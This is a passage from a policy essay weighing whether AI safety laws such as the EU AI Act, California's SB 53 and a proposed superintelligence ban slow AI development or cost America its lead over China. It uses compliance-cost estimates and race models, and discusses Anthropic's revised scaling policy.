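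Ten extra staff would therefore add about 3% to the cost of a training run at California's threshold, but 29% at the EU's. When the Code was published, its lead drafters warned that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission can also let developers contest the presumption, and the Code allows small companies to write less detailed reports. Without changes like these, a rule meant for a handful of rich companies could burden much poorer ones, as happened with the GDPR.

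### Why the evidence is thin

The laws are very new. California's has applied for less than a year, New York's hasn't started, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its powers only where these aren't enough. The GDPR had a similar start. Regulators took years to impose large fines, and a study that covered only the first few months would have missed much of the law's effect.

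The laws also mostly require what the largest developers were already doing. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI followed a few months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Developers had long released *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and risks, and SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report it requires. A law that requires what companies already do will have little effect on their speed.

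The laws still have some use, because a company can easily drop a voluntary promise when competition gets tougher, and one that breaks its published framework in California now risks a penalty. But developers may still rewrite the framework if they publish the change within 30 days and explain it. The small observed cost is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a law required much more testing than companies now do, or let a regulator block a release.

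Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Nearly every leading American developer sells in both Europe and California, so the laws bind them all at roughly the same time. Chinese developers are less exposed, but they differ in their chips, funding and government, and a difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect would include the effects of those differences.

The most expensive part of the AI Act, its duties for high-risk systems, has not yet taken effect. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The €193,000 estimate refers to these duties, which will apply to many more companies than the rules for advanced models. It is therefore too early to say that the Act has proved harmless or that it has crippled European industry.

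The delay isn't evidence of what the frontier duties cost, though. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the office's powers over developers of general-purpose models.

### Laws that are meant to stop development

All three laws leave developers free to build more capable models, and any slowdown they cause is a side effect. Some proposals would slow development on purpose. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and any system with one of the "precursor" traits it lists. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

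This bill aims to slow AI capability, so its supporters would count a slowdown as success. The argument from the GDPR therefore works differently here. If the government enforced a ban, American models would certainly be less capable than they would otherwise have been, which is clear without studies of patents or venture capital. The dispute is over whether the danger justifies that loss and whether developers abroad would stop too.

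The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definition of the precursors would criminalise AI systems that people already use. If so, the bill would remove existing products as well as block new ones, and the loss of availability would be far greater than Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT. Casar has since named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress, a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI. That ban would not affect today's chatbots, but AI developers already use AI for much of their own programming, so legislators would have to decide which uses count as self-improvement.

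Some rules fall between disclosure and a ban because they stop only some models. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk, the Senate draft would let the government block one, and the EU's Code asks developers to hold back such models themselves. How much a rule like this slows capability depends on how often models fail the test. If one model in 20 fails and its developer needs two months to fix it, the average delay is three days per model. If every model fails and nobody knows how to fix the problem, the rule amounts to a ban. No government has yet blocked a frontier model under these laws, so nobody knows which case is more realistic.

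## Whether a safety rule hands the lead to a rival

Many opponents of stronger safety laws accept that AI could be dangerous, but argue that a country that slowed its own developers would fall behind China and end up in more danger.

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That spring Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards and called for an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House published the plan that July as *Winning the Race*.

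Developers made similar arguments when the government asked for advice on the plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could harm national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. These companies would save money if the government took their advice.

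*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the underlying view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. As the paper defines this view, a country's priorities should be to avoid rules that slow its own frontier developers and to try to slow everyone else's.

### Does a lead last?

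In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects most of these statements and looks for the assumptions behind them. Abiri argues that deregulation makes strategic sense only if a lead won by moving fast lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first without rules makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of haste. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

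Abiri argues against a lasting lead, pointing out that the best American model's advantage in users' votes shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Know-how spreads through published research, open models and people who change jobs. The cost of matching GPT-3's performance fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022.

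These figures show that rivals soon match any particular achievement, but not that they catch up overall. Percentage gaps in user votes mean little, and the MMLU benchmark had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. By the time they match a particular American ability, American developers have usually moved on to something better.

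Abiri is right that a country can't win first and regulate later if its rivals will have the same technology within a year. The best reply is that a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this speedup has begun. He believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors.

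Suppose country A develops AI that doubles the speed of research, and country B develops it six months later. In those six months, A does as much research as it used to do in a year. B then speeds up too, so it is still six months behind, but the gap in what the two countries' systems can do is twice as large. The same lead in months can therefore matter more than it used to.

### Do rules slow developers?

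Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, where *drag* is the share of development speed that those who must follow a rule lose because of it. The name is confusing because the argument for deregulation needs drag to be high. Abiri denies that it is high and argues that good rules often speed up innovation. The examples come from many industries, and several don't support this claim.

- The British financial regulator lets some new companies test products under supervision, and they win approval 40% faster than through its ordinary process. This compares a light form of regulation with a heavier one, so it can't show that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones.
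- The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9. That is impressive, but a review of 9.9 months would still take longer than America's whole lead over China.
- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation was the main thing that would help a market grow. The survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.
- IBM reported that shared standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58%. IBM sells software for governing AI, and the result concerns paperwork, not the training of better models.

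Abiri also argues that China regulates AI more heavily than Americans assume, and cites a report that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months during a security assessment. If the report is accurate, this is one of the clearest examples of a safety-like rule causing a long delay, and it weakens the argument that such rules do little to slow AI. However, most of the wait came before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and Baidu could keep improving its model in the meantime, so the delay mainly affected the chatbot's availability.

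Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year by one estimate. This suggests that the burden depends on the rule. The cloud study, which found that the GDPR raised software firms' costs by 0.62%, is better evidence that the burden can be small than anything on Abiri's list, though the GDPR is a privacy law rather than a safety rule.

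### Does being first without rules make a country safer?

The case for deregulation rests on the idea that AI, like a weapon, protects whoever has the best version. Abiri's main objection is that AI spreads too easily for the leader to keep that advantage. If an American company builds a model that can help someone design a pathogen, a thief can copy the model if the company fails to secure it, and anyone can remove its safeguards if the company publishes it. The race then gives enemies a weapon they might not have built themselves.

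This is the strongest part of the article, though Abiri is careless with some of the evidence. Abiri writes that the weights of Llama 3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked within days, citing an article from March 2023. The model that leaked then was the first LLaMA. Meta released Llama 3 a year later and published its weights on purpose.

A bigger problem is that easy spread also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If dangerous abilities reach everyone within months, an American safety law can delay them and reduce accidents at American companies, but it can't stop a developer elsewhere from releasing a dangerous model. Abiri proposes international coordination, but the article describes how little of it exists. The main binding commitment in the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 was to meet again. The United States and China also each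 cite the other as a reason to hold back on regulation, and China dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules.

A few safety rules would help even a government that cared only about winning. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a law that includes strong security for model weights, outside testing, and a federal power to block unsafe models. Protecting weights slows a developer a little, but it also makes it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing them.

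### How many days a rule costs

A rough formula for the effect on a lead is

time lost = drag × period

If the 0.62% rise in costs slowed a developer in proportion, the developer would lose 0.0062 × 365, or about two days a year. The table compares this delay with those under stricter rules, using the four-to-eight-month lead that American models had over Chinese ones in mid-2026. It assumes that the rival doesn't slow down and that the developer releases four models a year.

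| Rule | Time lost in a year | What is left of a 4-month lead | What is left of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62% drag | 2 days | 120 days | 241 days |
| 10% drag | 37 days | 85 days | 206 days |
| 30-day test before each release, while work on the next model continues | 30 days, for released models only | 92 days | 213 days |
| 30-day test before each release, while work on the next model waits | 120 days | 2 days | 123 days |
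| Six-month pause | 183 days | None (the rival is 61 days ahead) | 60 days |

The rows for the 30-day test show that its effect depends heavily on whether a developer may keep training while it waits. If it can, the public gets every model a month late, but the delay doesn't grow and the developer's best internal model is no worse. If all work stops for each test, the developer loses 120 days, a third of the year, and would lose another 120 in a second year.

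The main weakness of the 0.62% row is that it measures cost, which is not the same as delay. A company can hire ten more people to write safety reports without delaying anything, or lose months at almost no expense while waiting for a regulator's answer, as Meta did for 11 months in Europe. If the extra cost came out of the budget for computing power, the delay might not build up. A developer that triples its computing power every year and gives up 0.62% of it is about two days behind, and is still about two days behind a year later.

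The assumption that the rival keeps its pace is also doubtful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. If a third of China's progress came from American models, a six-month pause would shorten America's lead by about four months instead of six. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, and it would probably shrink during a long pause as Chinese developers learned to manage without American models.

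A delay can also protect a lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Suppose a company is seven months ahead and theft of its weights would erase that lead. Six weeks is about 20% of seven months, so a six-week delay that was certain to prevent the theft would increase the expected lead whenever the chance of theft was above about 20%.

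The size of the lead is also uncertain, and the results in the table depend on it. A six-month pause would use up a four-month lead but leave two months of an eight-month one. Small delays would not threaten the American lead on any current estimate, but a long pause that bound only American companies could end it.

### Why a narrow race makes developers careless

The calculation treats safety as something a government imposes. Developers also choose how careful to be, and competition affects their choice. The best-known model of this is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a clear account of it. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows the developer down, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins the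 race, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

For example, developer A has a capability of 1.0, developer B has 0.7, and each cares only about winning. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.5, and B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. A is sure to win only if it lowers its safety level to just under 0.3, where B can't beat it even by ignoring safety completely. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, although A is well ahead and would have liked to be safer.

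A's safety level equals its lead, so a smaller lead means a more dangerous winner. The pressure to cut safety also depends on how much the developers mind losing. If B valued A's success half as much as its own, B would gain nothing by undercutting A until A's safety level rose above 0.6. Politicians who describe second place as a catastrophe increase that pressure.

Now suppose that a government requires a safety level of at least 0.5.

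| Rule | A's safety level | B's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.3 | 0 | A | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for A only | 0.5 | 0.2 | B | 80% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both | 0.8 | 0.5 | A | 20% |

The middle row best supports the argument against regulation, because a rule that binds only the leader makes it lose the race and makes disaster more likely. The bottom row best supports a common rule. B can no longer choose a safety level below 0.5, so A can choose 0.8 and still win. With a larger lead, even a rule for A alone does no harm. If B's capability were 0.4, A would choose 0.6 without any law, so a minimum of 0.5 would change nothing.

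*To regulate or not* (2019), a later model by The Anh Han and colleagues, has developers choose between safety and speed over many steps. Careful developers pay an extra cost and move at normal speed, while careless ones avoid that cost and move faster, but risk a setback that hurts only themselves. If a race takes 20 steps and carelessness makes a developer 1.25 times as fast, the careless developer finishes when a careful rival has completed 16 steps.

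A simplified version of this race shows why developers might all be careless even though they would all do better if they were careful. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. A careless developer has a 30% chance of a failure that knocks it out, and its rival then wins unless it has failed too. If neither fails, a careless developer beats a careful one, and two careful or two careless developers have equal chances. The table shows each developer's expected winnings, ignoring the cost of being careful.

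| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 30 |
| Developer is careless | 70 | 45.5 |

Each side does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both end up with 45.5, when a rule that made both careful would give each of them 50. If the chance of failure were above 50%, carelessness would no longer be the better choice and they wouldn't need a rule.

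That last result depends on careless developers bearing the risk themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster hurts everyone, and finds that a large enough prize for the winner keeps all the developers racing however terrible the disaster would be. Intuitively, a developer who expects a rival to release something equally dangerous gains little safety by waiting and loses the prize, so fear of a disaster is a poor substitute for a safety rule.

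All of these models treat safety only as a burden, although a company may gain from protecting its weights or building a more reliable product. They also assume that everyone is racing for the same prize, whereas Chan suggested in testimony to Congress that China is more interested in spreading AI through its economy. Still, they show that the argument about rivals depends on whether the rule binds the rival too.

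### Rules that reach foreign companies

The GDPR partly addresses the concern about foreign rivals because it also binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe. The AI Act and California's law also apply to developers based elsewhere. A Chinese company that wants European customers must therefore meet the same requirements as an American one, at least on paper.

Market rules bind a foreign company only as long as the market is worth more to it than compliance costs. Suppose a foreign developer makes $200 million a year in profit in Europe. It will accept a testing duty that costs $10 million, but it will leave if the rule would delay its best model by six months and cost it $1 billion elsewhere. Market rules therefore work best on foreign rivals when compliance is cheap, while the fear of losing the lead is mostly about expensive rules.

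A laboratory that works for its own government or sells only at home can ignore foreign law. A developer that publishes its weights may earn little from the people who download them, so fines and bans threaten it less. Rules on sales also don't stop a company from building a more capable model and using it internally, and a rival that used such a model to speed up its research would gain the most important advantage. Binding these rivals would take a treaty or another agreement between governments.

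### From privacy to safety

Privacy law mostly limits the data available for AI. This matters most when developers can't replace the data they lose, and language models seem to perform well without the 8% of web text whose owners object to its use. Safety law imposes tests, delays or limits on the system itself, without restricting its data. A duty to test should therefore reduce a model's capabilities even less than the GDPR did, but a duty to wait or stop directly delays developers, which the GDPR seldom did.

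Privacy enforcement resembles a strict safety rule when regulators stop an activity, as with Italy's block on ChatGPT and the pause in Meta's training on European posts. But OpenAI could keep developing its models during the block, and Meta had plenty of other data. A law that stopped the training of a frontier model would leave the developer no such alternative, so these cases provide little evidence of how far it would set the developer back.

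The evidence on fixed costs is the part of the privacy research that applies best to safety rules. But California and New York exempt smaller developers from the main duties in their safety laws, and large developers can easily afford to comply.

If the GDPR barely slowed AI, that may be because it barely changed what AI developers did, so its record should give safety advocates only limited comfort. Before 2018, developers trained on personal data from most of the web. They still do, and regulators have mostly asked them for notices and objection forms. A safety law with the same record would burden developers little and prevent very little. The same doubt applies to the laws in California and New York, which largely require what the biggest developers were already doing.

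Still, a rule that costs little can be useful. Apertus's developers greatly reduced their model's ability to recite its training text by skipping 2% of the tokens. In a post about its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons at "reasonable costs" to the company. Judging a rule therefore requires measuring what it prevented as well as what it cost, but studies of the GDPR have concentrated on the cost.

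Privacy laws and safety laws also differ in who benefits. When France protects its residents' data, most of the benefit stays in France, so its government has reason to pass such a law whatever other countries do. If America prevents an AI-made pandemic, everyone in the world benefits, but American companies bear the cost. Each country would rather another country bore it. Governments are therefore likely to pass weaker safety laws than would be best for the world, even if they fully understand the danger.

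### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies face the same problem, as Anthropic's attempt to solve it alone shows. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety requirements in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

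Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. If one careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral promises make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

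Anthropic also gave two reasons that have less to do with competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so a pause would have rested on weak evidence. And one company may be unable to put in place, on its own, some of the safeguards that future models would have needed. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". A promise to pause until Anthropic had such security could have stopped it from developing frontier models for years.

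The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises, in two cases, to delay models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

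Anthropic no longer promises to delay in the most likely case, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model predicts the least safety in that case. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before a competitor forced it to.

Critics saw this as a broken promise. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some people concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. They have a point, because a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May 2026.

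Even the remaining promises would be hard to keep. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the company discovers a serious safety problem while it has a two-month lead. The policy would require a delay, which the author guesses could cost the company $2 billion in value per day, or about $120 billion over the two months. The author expects that Anthropic would face enormous pressure to try the cheapest fixes first.

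Anthropic reasons about companies much as Vance and Cruz reason about countries, but it reaches a different conclusion. It wants the law to bind every frontier developer, so that no single company loses by being careful. An American law could do this for American companies, whose models are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart". It couldn't bind Chinese developers, so the United States could still lose ground to China under a strict law.

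The law proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In his September essay, he says that an extra year or two for safety research before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than any current estimate of America's lead over China, so America couldn't slow down for that long without falling behind unless China slowed down too. Amodei proposes talks with China, along with continued export controls on chips.

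A rule that slows every company would also suit the one in front, as in the race example, where A still wins under the common rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's interest in a slowdown is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it does little to show that the rules are unnecessary.

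So far, the shared American rules for pacing are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Such an agreement may help companies that already want to be careful, but it barely changes the payoffs in the race models, because a company can still gain by breaking it to move faster.

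Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can sometimes slow down alone, even after dropping a promise to do so. Lotz reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, though the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, and no law requires the company to continue it.
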